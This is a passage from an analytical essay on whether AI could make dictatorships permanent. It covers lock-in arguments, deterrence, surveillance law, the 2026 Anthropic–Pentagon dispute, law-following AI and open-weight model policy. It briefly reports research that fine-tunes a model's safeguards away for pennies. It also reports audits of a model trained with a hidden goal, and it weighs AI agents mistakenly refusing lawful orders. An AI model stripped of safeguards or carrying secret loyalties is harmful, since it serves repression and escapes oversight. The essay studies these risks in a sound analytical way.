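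Next, AI systems would have to do the work that officials, police and soldiers do now. Human institutions change partly because each generation interprets its instructions a little differently, and the goals of AI systems could also drift if each system trained the next. If each generation had a 1 percent chance of an unnoticed change, the original goals would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations. Finnveden and colleagues propose consulting preserved copies of the original system, which could judge whether its successors still had the same aims and help replace those that didn't.

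Finally, the institution needs protection from anyone who might destroy it. If it had uncontested military and economic power, neither rebels nor foreign rivals could defeat it, and it could spread its equipment widely enough to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

Some researchers argue that it is technically possible for AI to keep a regime in power indefinitely, but they don't claim that this is likely. It would require AI that can replace people throughout the government and army, a group that wants to preserve its goals, and a way to prevent outside interference. Above all, the AI would have to reliably do what that group intends. AI safety researchers call the difficulty of achieving this the alignment problem.

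Solving the alignment problem would prevent AI systems from pursuing aims that nobody gave them. It would also give a dictator AI systems that always obey him. If he relied on AI before the problem was solved, he might lose control of the state, but his citizens would not necessarily gain any. The AI or the engineers who maintain it might hold power instead.

Others have found the idea of lock-in plausible but underdeveloped. The writer Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, calls lock-in a weak point in his own case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* supplied much of the missing detail, but no one can test a claim about millions of years. The careers organization 80,000 Hours considers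 such outcomes fairly unlikely. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites serious technical obstacles and resistance from citizens and the rest of the world.

An AI system that obeyed a regime for two centuries would be enough to make the regime permanent for everyone now alive. This would require much less of the technology than keeping a regime in power for millions of years.

### Peace between states can protect tyrants

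In the argument for lock-in, the regime is safe from foreign rivals because it has overwhelming power. Mutual deterrence could give it much of the same safety without such power, if its rivals were too afraid of retaliation to attack. George Orwell imagined something similar in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), where three superstates that cannot conquer one another are each free to do as they like to their own people.

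Foreign intervention removed only 5 percent of the leaders in Svolik's table, but its disappearance could matter more than this implies, because the figure leaves out most of the ways war threatens a ruler. Argentina's military dictator, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of his army's surrender to Britain in the Falklands in 1982, and the country held free elections the next year. Because his own generals removed him, a count of causes might record his fall as a coup. Greece's junta collapsed in 1974 after its attempt to take over Cyprus led Turkey to invade the island.

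Foreign armies have also ended some of the worst regimes, including Nazi Germany and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge. And the fear of defeat can force a ruler to treat people better. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, soon after Napoleon crushed its army, partly because its reformers believed free men would fight harder for the state.

If great powers stop fighting one another, their rulers escape these dangers. That is a drawback of a stable peace, though a war between nuclear-armed states would be a terrible way to avoid it. AI could make the drawback worse by also removing threats from inside the country. In the earlier example, preventing every coup, uprising and assassination still left a 0.5 percent yearly risk from abroad. Reliable deterrence could remove most of that risk.

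Deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would also work against entrenchment if it stopped any government from gaining control of the world. Several independent countries would survive, and some might remain free. People under a dictatorship could still learn about life elsewhere, and a few could escape. Caplan's argument implies that this matters a great deal, because he thinks foreign examples helped weaken the Soviet Union.

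A world government would remove both the danger of foreign defeat and the example set by other countries. Caplan warned that people who favor one as a way to manage global risks could help bring about something worse, and 80,000 Hours raises the same concern about international bodies set up to monitor and enforce rules on dangerous technology. Such a body might prevent many disasters if it remained limited, but if a single faction captured it, no government would be outside its reach.

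The peace kept by nuclear deterrence might not last. Guests on a Forethought podcast in November 2026 discussed whether American dominance in space could break deterrence. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in regular use, the United States might have about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity and could deploy interceptors against missiles. Avi Parrack, one of the guests, expects the United States to build the means to break deterrence but not use them. If deterrence did fail, foreign powers could overthrow dictators more easily, but the strongest country would have less to fear from anyone.

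### Do competition and emigration still punish bad rule?

A ruler safe from invasion might still suffer if his economy stagnated or his most capable people left. The Cato Institute argues against world government partly because people could no longer "vote with their feet" if the same government ruled everywhere.

Emigration has sometimes been a powerful check on regimes. East Germany lost more than 2.5 million people before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped that way, and their departure encouraged the protests that brought down the regime.

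But a government can survive losing much of its population. Nearly 8 million Venezuelans, roughly a quarter of the population, have left since 2014 without driving President Nicolás Maduro from office. American forces seized him in January 2026, and his vice president took over. Emigration can even help a dictator. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people most likely to leave are often those who would have protested most effectively.

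AI weakens this check further if it does the work of those who leave. A government has a reason to keep its doctors and engineers content while it depends on them, but it may be glad to see the critics among them leave if AI can replace them.

Economic competition would remain, but its effect depends on what a ruler loses by falling behind. If two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 6 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the first economy will be about four times as large after 50 years. In an age of conquest, that difference could let the faster-growing country conquer the slower one. If the slower country's nuclear weapons still deter the faster one, its ruler may be able to stay in power despite the gap, as North Korea's rulers have.

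If competition pushes governments to automate, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a dictatorship that automated quickly could outgrow a democracy that took time to protect its workers. Earlier totalitarian states suffered because frightened people are poor innovators, but AI might do much of the innovating in future ones.

Some forces work against the concentration of power. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country produces more than a quarter of the world's income, and AI might spread widely enough to keep power dispersed. Most powerful people also have an interest in preventing a single group from taking everything, since they would probably not belong to it. Competition could therefore preserve several powers, even if it did little for the people living under them.

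### The Forethought estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 under the name nonplus, gives probabilities for a much more extreme outcome, in which a handful of people control the whole future of humanity. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up with that control at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem.

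More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent. They are less likely mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

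The numbers combine intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates, though more detailed ones. Breaking a question into parts can expose bad reasoning, but the results are still guesses. For example, a hypothetical route with three steps that are 40, 50 and 50 percent likely has a 10 percent chance overall. If each step is 10 percentage points less likely, the overall chance falls to about 5 percent. Few people could say with confidence which set of guesses is better, so nonplus gives wide ranges.

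The probability also depends on the two assumptions. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that both hold would put the probability from these routes at about 12 percent. The other half of cases would not be safe either, because superintelligent AI poses other dangers if the alignment problem is unsolved.

The estimate also does not cover every outcome that matters here. Twenty-five people could in principle govern well, or share their power later. A dictator could also entrench himself in one country without controlling anything beyond its borders. The chance of that happening somewhere may well be higher than 23 percent, since it requires much less power, but the Forethought figures do not include an estimate of it.

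### Why permanence matters morally

A tyranny that lasts longer harms more people, or harms the same people for longer. If a regime oppresses 100 million people for 30 years, the total is 3 billion person-years of oppression. If it lasts for a thousand years and its population stays the same size, the total is 100 billion.

Economists often discount future costs, which would give those later years less weight. At a rate of 2 percent a year, oppression that lasted forever would count as only about 50 years of it today. A 30-year dictatorship would count as about 23 years, so making it permanent would only about double the harm. But many philosophers hold that discounting makes sense for money, because people can invest it, but not for suffering, which matters as much in 500 years as it does now.

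A permanent regime also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political theory should focus less on who ought to rule than on how to limit the damage bad rulers do and remove them without bloodshed. Suppose one new ruler in ten is a tyrant. If the country can remove tyrants after 5 years and keep good rulers for 20, it will spend less than 3 percent of its time under tyranny in the long run. If its first ruler stays forever, it has a 10 percent chance of permanent tyranny.

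Even a well-meaning ruler could do lasting harm by making the beliefs of his own time permanent. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and many educated people defended it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses its abolition to argue that society should not lock in its present values, since later generations may see some of them as terrible errors.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord classes a dystopia humanity could never recover from as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. This applies most clearly to a regime that controls the whole world. If a regime is entrenched in one country while others remain free, humanity still has a future, though the people in that country may not share in it.

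Multiplying harm by duration can also give too much weight to speculation. A one-in-a-million chance of a tyranny lasting a billion years has the same expected duration as a certain tyranny of a thousand years, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Entrenchment is a concern even without such estimates. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Even if AI only doubled how long a typical dictatorship lasts, many of these people would not live to see theirs end.

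## What else could limit a government's use of AI on its citizens?

Laws, AI companies, the design of AI systems and export controls can all make it harder for a government to use AI against its own people. But these limits depend on people who are willing to enforce them, and the governments with the best AI can usually overrule or replace those people.

### Laws that exempt security agencies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several uses of AI that would help a repressive government. Officials may not penalize people based on a general score for their social behavior, or predict crimes purely from someone's profile or personality. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and even then they generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority.

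None of this applies to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public agency or a private contractor runs it. A domestic intelligence service could therefore use a system that the Act forbids to the police. The Act applies again if police use the same system against ordinary crime, because the system is then no longer used exclusively for those purposes. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned demands on phone and internet companies, and the ruling mostly doesn't cover agencies that collect data themselves.

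Even the rules for police have gaps. The Act regulates facial recognition on recorded footage as high-risk but doesn't ban it. Moscow police used recorded footage to find people who had attended the Navalny rally in 2021.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law to ban Budapest's Pride march and let police identify participants by facial recognition. Civil rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act, but the law took effect. More than 100,000 people marched in June, and the police then said they would not fine them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the Act did.

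The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. A government does not have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and the treaty does not cover national defense. Exempt security activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions, but the treaty does not create a court to check that they do.

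The European Court of Human Rights can review a government's use of AI on its citizens, including use by security agencies. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) it ruled that Moscow police had violated a protester's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him. He had ridden the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. By then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia for invading Ukraine, and Russian law required officials to ignore the court's new judgments.

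British law gives judges a larger role but still leaves intelligence agencies a lot of freedom. The Data Protection Act 2018 generally bars the agencies from making important decisions about a person by computer alone. That rule and others don't apply when an exemption is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security". A minister's certificate is conclusive evidence that the exemption is required, though people it directly affects can appeal to a tribunal.

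A 2024 amendment to Britain's surveillance law also made it easier for the agencies to keep large datasets in which people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". One reason was to help the agencies train machine-learning systems. Judges approve the categories of data in advance, but a government with a majority in Parliament could change the law again.

### Data that American agencies buy

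American agencies rely on a gap in the law to buy phone location data. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. A 1986 law also restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government. But neither rule clearly covers a data broker that collects locations from phone apps and sells them to anyone who pays. Government lawyers have argued that buying what any company could buy is not a search.

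The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to close this gap, but the Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended. Intelligence agencies adopted their own rules for sensitive purchased data the same year. These rules are easier to remove than a law because the officials who wrote them can change them.

Government purchases of personal data were less dangerous when analysts had to read the data themselves. If one analyst could assemble five profiles a day, profiling a million people would take 200,000 working days. A language model could do most of that work quickly, and the law would not have to change.

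### Do talks on autonomous weapons cover the police?

International talks on autonomous weapons mostly concern war. Governments have held them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A 2001 amendment extended the treaty to civil wars but excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The treaty would therefore not cover a police drone that picked out protesters and shot them.

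A new protocol could cover policing, because the amendment lets later protocols set their own scope, but members decide by consensus, so any government that wants such drones can block it. Human Rights Watch has called for a separate treaty that would apply to law enforcement as well as war. The UN General Assembly held consultations on autonomous weapons in 2025 and could adopt a treaty by majority vote, but a government that voted against it would not have to join.

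### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the military replaced the company.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The terms allowed foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

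The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it.

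Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly that the law had not caught up with AI (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle, but he said current models were too unreliable for them. He also accepted that the Department of War could choose another supplier.

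The government argued that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might alter or disable Claude during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the questions to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president that January, and notes that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

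A Pentagon spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department had no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This doesn't settle the dispute, because if buying and analyzing location data is lawful, an official could do a great deal of it and sincerely deny carrying out illegal surveillance.

The government's argument about democratic control is stronger. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Neither point explains why the department needed to punish Anthropic when it could have bought from another company.

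### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so two courts reviewed the decision.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defense procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
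| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Strikes down this designation and blocks the wider bans | Keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She pointed out that Michael emailed the company on March 4, a day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it was running on the department's systems. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain sabotage.

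In Washington, the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that motives don't matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion but not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

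On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned several rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

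A victory would remove the label but would not restore the limits on surveillance, because Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers. The department stopped using Claude in early October, about two months later than planned because so many of its systems contained it, according to a BBC report summarized in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

### How much can a supplier's refusal achieve?

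Other companies quickly took Anthropic's place. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on February 27, the day of Trump's order. On May 1 the department announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for what it called "lawful operational use", as quoted by DW.

One commander's refusal may stop a crackdown that needs ten, but a government that needs an AI model needs only one company to agree. Suppose eight companies could supply a suitable model and each is 70 percent likely to refuse. If they decide independently, all eight will refuse only 6 percent of the time (0.7^8 ≈ 0.06). A government can lower that chance further by making refusal expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which other suppliers are probably aware of.

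Still, the dispute may have led to tighter limits on surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that OpenAI's first contract restricted only the monitoring of Americans' "private information", which left out much of the data that brokers sell. On March 2, after criticism of the deal, OpenAI and the Department of War added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also says that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

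The amended contract covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Tech Policy Press asks what this means for Americans whose records are in a large dataset that an agency analyzes for another reason. An agency could say it was looking for foreign spies and did not intend to monitor anyone else in the data.

Enforcement of a contract's limits may matter more than their wording. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and it could not see how the department used Claude, so it relied on the department to obey them. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff who hold security clearances, so it has a better chance of noticing a violation and could then end the contract. But a company that wants to keep a large customer has a reason not to look closely for violations, and secrecy rules could stop its staff from telling the public what they found.

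### Withdrawing access from abroad

Anthropic's shutdown of its two most advanced models in June 2026 shows how quickly foreign users can lose AI they reach over the internet. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license before any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day and asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access everywhere, LBC reports.

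A foreign ruler whose police rely on an American AI model could therefore lose access to it during an uprising. But Washington acted on its own national security grounds, not to protect anyone from repression, and the shutdown affected friendly democracies as well as dictatorships. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the move as an unprecedented and legally questionable use of export law.

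A cutoff like this also has limited effect on a ruler who prepares for it. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, and a slightly older model is good enough for most surveillance. Each cutoff gives governments another reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI that refuses to break the law could limit a government without relying on a company to object. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for demand them. The agents would have to obey at least the core of constitutional and criminal law.

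Earlier legal scholars imagined translating laws into computer code, which is feasible only for a few simple rules. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current AI models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law does with corporations, but without treating the agents as people. An agent told to hack a journalist's phone would work out that this is a crime and decline. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would do whatever their boss wanted.

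This answers much of the complaint about Anthropic, because legislators and courts would set the limits rather than a company. A government that asks for "all lawful uses" should not object to a model that refuses only unlawful uses.

People disagree about what is lawful. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that brutal interrogation methods, including waterboarding, did not amount to torture. The department withdrew its main memo two years later. An AI that deferred to official legal advice would have complied with the interrogations. It would have refused if it had relied on its own reading of the law, but that would have given whoever trained it a good deal of influence over government policy.

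Officials could also hide an illegal purpose by dividing the work among AI agents into tasks that might each look lawful. One agent could compile the addresses of people who attended a protest, a second could check which of them hold government jobs, and a third could draft dismissal letters that cite poor performance.

Mistaken refusals are a problem too. If a department gives its agents 100,000 lawful instructions a day and they wrongly refuse one in a thousand, it will face 100 mistaken refusals daily. Some could come at dangerous moments, as the majority in Washington feared. Officials would want a way to override refusals, and they could use the same override to make agents follow illegal orders.

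### Measures against coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI follow the law, but they don't rely on that alone. They propose several other safeguards against a small group using AI to seize power:

- Rules for legitimate use would forbid government AI to serve a party or faction. No one person could direct enough military AI to carry out a coup, and armies would buy systems from several suppliers.
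- Independent experts would audit models for secret loyalties, and strong security would make it hard for anyone to insert them.
- Several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group could use them alone. Developers would also share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power.

They want governments to write these measures into contracts and laws, and legislatures to hire enough technical staff to check compliance. Shared access to AI could also help. A parliament or court with its own capable AI could examine a ministry's records or test its legal arguments, which it could not do if only the president's office had such a system.

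Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, having used the model only as an ordinary customer would, without access to its parameters or training data. Auditors therefore probably need such access, which a government could deny them on grounds of secrecy. The hidden goal was also a quirk planted for the test, and a secret loyalty planted by a skilled conspirator might be harder to find.

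Buying from several suppliers protects an army against a secret loyalty in any one company's models. But a government with several suppliers can also more easily drop a company that refuses to help with repression, as the Department of War did with Anthropic.

These measures work best against a faction that has to act in secret. They offer less protection when the whole government supports repression, because an auditor looking for secret loyalties would find nothing wrong with a model that openly obeys the head of state.

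### If the government writes the law or trains the model

AI that follows the law protects citizens only as well as their laws do, and a government can make repression legal. In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its army. An AI that followed Russian law would have helped police find people who had told the truth about the war.

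A contract could tie the government's use of AI to the law as it stood on a certain date. OpenAI says its contract does this, so that use of its systems must meet current standards even if the government later weakens them. The clauses it has published are less clear. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but name the main surveillance laws only by title, and Congress has amended those laws many times. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) found nothing in the published terms that would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies.

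Freezing the law also takes power away from later voters. People might accept this for a short list of protections, much as constitutions make some rights hard to repeal. Someone would still have to enforce the list against a government that wanted to drop it.

A government can also train its own model, or retrain an existing one to remove its safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could have blocked that training because it controlled the model, but nobody can block a government from retraining a model once it holds the parameters itself, as it can with any open-weight model.

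But a government that has promised to keep a safeguard takes a risk by removing it. Engineers have to retrain the AI, and one of them may leak what the government is doing. A legislature that has required AI to follow the law can ask for audits and cut funding. Such requirements are more effective in a country with working courts and a free press, where breaking them would cause a scandal, but they do little to restrain an established dictator.

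### Controls on surveillance exports

Export controls have an advantage over domestic law because the repressive government can't repeal them. The exporting country enforces them against its own companies, so the buyer can only look for another seller.

Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold facial recognition, cameras and emotion-analysis software to Chinese authorities and universities. The EU tightened its export rules the following year. Exporters now need permission to sell surveillance technology that isn't on the EU's control list if their government tells them it may be for use "in connection with internal repression" or serious human rights violations. They must also notify the authorities if they find through their own checks that it is intended for such use.

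These rules cover only products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", and much of the surveillance in Moscow and Xinjiang isn't covert. The European Commission's 2024 guidance excludes ordinary street cameras from the definition and includes facial recognition only in some cases. General-purpose language models are even harder to bring under the definition, because their developers did not design them for surveillance.

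China's sales are a larger obstacle. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Martin Beraja and three co-authors found in a 2023 study that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, particularly in years of unrest. If European and American companies stop selling, many of these governments will buy from China instead.

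Western controls still matter for products that other countries' companies can't match, such as the most advanced chips, although facial recognition can run on much cheaper hardware. Controls can also raise prices, delay a purchase and keep companies from profiting from abuse. They can't do much about repression in China or the United States, since both countries make their own surveillance technology.

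## Does the objection change who should have dangerous AI capabilities?

The objection is a good reason to limit how governments use AI on their own populations. Publishing a model that can design a pathogen would be a poor response to it, because that would arm private attackers without taking any capabilities away from governments.

Several writers make this objection. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that many of the deadliest events in history were "states murdering people, quashing economic development, or causing famines, within their own borders." Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in an essay excerpted by Binance that no company can do a person nearly as much damage as a government can. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) calls governments "poor stewards" of AI and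 argues that rules for private developers won't stop governments from racing to put AI into their armies.

### Four ways to allocate the same capabilities

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather have several responsible states keep the models that could be turned into weapons than see those models published or let one state seek a monopoly. They also compare different levels of government control over AI companies, but they don't compare how much control the public has over the government.

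The objection suggests splitting their preferred option in two, by whether anyone can stop the states from using AI against their own people. Leaving out the monopoly and adding a ban gives four allocations. The figures below are invented. One unit stands for 100,000 expected deaths over the next twenty years, or a loss of freedom that someone judges equally bad.

| Invented units of expected harm | Private attack | War | Repression | Entrenchment | Total |
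|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few states | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Everyone, through open-weight models | 60 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 135 |
| A few states under enforceable domestic limits | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| No one | 5 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 50 |

The 60 for private attack represents a 6 percent chance of an attack that kills 100 million people, and the 10 represents a 1 percent chance. War is equally likely in the first three rows because the great powers have the capabilities in all three. A ban on more advanced AI would leave governments with the systems they use now, which can already support a good deal of repression. The last two rows assume that the limits and the ban hold.

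With these numbers, leaving the capabilities to a few states is better than open release. That ranking reverses if the chance of the private attack under open release is below 2.5 percent instead of 6. It also reverses if entrenchment is more than 4.5 times as bad as assumed in the table, because open release is assumed to cut that harm from 30 to 20. But if open release does nothing to prevent entrenchment, giving entrenchment more weight cannot reverse the ranking. So a critic who fears permanent tyranny above all has to show that wide access to AI makes tyrants less secure.

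### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known reason to prioritize the threat of private attack. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed, but one might be black, which stands for a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and batteries. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have thousands of such people.

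Bostrom argues that punishment would not stop everyone willing to devastate civilization, even if the police caught them all, because some people don't care what happens to them afterwards. Deterring half of them would reduce the danger very little. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one willing user or 100,000 to devastate civilization. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, halving the number of willing people makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is about 6 percent (log 2 ÷ 5).

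Bostrom concludes that a government facing a black ball of this kind would need to watch everyone. He imagines a tag worn around the neck that streams video and sound to AI systems, which alert an officer when someone does something suspicious. He estimates that giving everyone in the world a tag would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's income. Some dangers would also require a global authority able to overrule governments that refused to take part.

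He does not recommend building this system now. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress for good. He claims that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations. Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complain that critics often miss this point, including in that essay.

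The essay's better argument is that Bostrom's remedy might not reduce the risk of catastrophe. A world government with such powers would first have to keep itself in office, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back technologies that might create rivals, and develop the most destructive weapons for itself. The essay favors faster progress in defenses such as vaccines and protective equipment. One commenter replies that inventing a vaccine at the same time as a virus doesn't make people safe, because an attacker has to release the virus only once, while the vaccine has to reach everybody.

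Bostrom's hypothesis also weakens the case for open release as a protection against tyranny. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An attack with an engineered virus that killed millions would probably lead to much harsher measures, and many frightened voters would welcome them. Open release could therefore increase repression by making such an attack more likely.

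### Howard's case against restricting access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting access would itself dangerously concentrate power. Nobody, he says, can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, any more than a computer or a pen. A regulator who wants certainty must therefore keep the model itself from the public and permit only a limited service, such as a chatbot. People at the company that built the model would still have full access to it. They could retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their advantage would grow.

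Restriction would also fail to keep dangerous AI from people with power or few scruples. A model is a file of numbers, so spies or criminals who steal it can copy it for free. Governments and large companies could train their own, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million for a model like GPT-4. Only people with neither money nor criminal contacts would be left without access. They could once have hoped to overthrow an elite with this much power by force, but Howard fears that with AI surveillance "even violence will be an ineffective solution".

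To represent his argument in the table, suppose thieves obtain the restricted model. The harm from private attack rises to 60 while ordinary citizens still go without the model, and the first row's total becomes 150, worse than open release. On these numbers, restriction is the worse policy if the chance of theft is above 70 percent. Howard's case is therefore much stronger if AI companies can't protect their models. In an open letter that Willison (2026) describes in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies including Microsoft and Nvidia likewise argue that closed models are not inherently safe because intruders can breach them. But a company that discovers misuse of its service can close the account, while nobody can recall a published model.

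Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. People who did harm with AI would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass safety checks. He would also secure equipment such as DNA printers, which is a good idea regardless of who has the models. But liability is a threat of punishment, which will not deter someone willing to die in an attack.

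He has held this view even as AI has improved. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that AI able to improve itself should be opened up and that people should "democratize it as much as possible". He criticized Anthropic for using its best model in its own AI research while preventing others from doing the same. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, similarly warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on AI that they cannot inspect, adapt or control.

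Both of them worry at least as much about companies as about governments. Howard suggests that whoever controls the best models could become more powerful than any state. Spreading the models would reduce a company's advantage over its customers and competitors, but it is much less clear that it would reduce a government's advantage over its citizens.

### Who gains when a developer publishes a model?

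A police ministry can download an open-weight model as easily as a dissident can. Whether citizens gain on balance depends partly on what their government could do without it. The table illustrates this using Dragu and Lupu's model of preventive repression, with the same simple cost assumptions as before. It assumes that AI helps the government more than the opposition, and a lower cost factor means that a side's work is easier.

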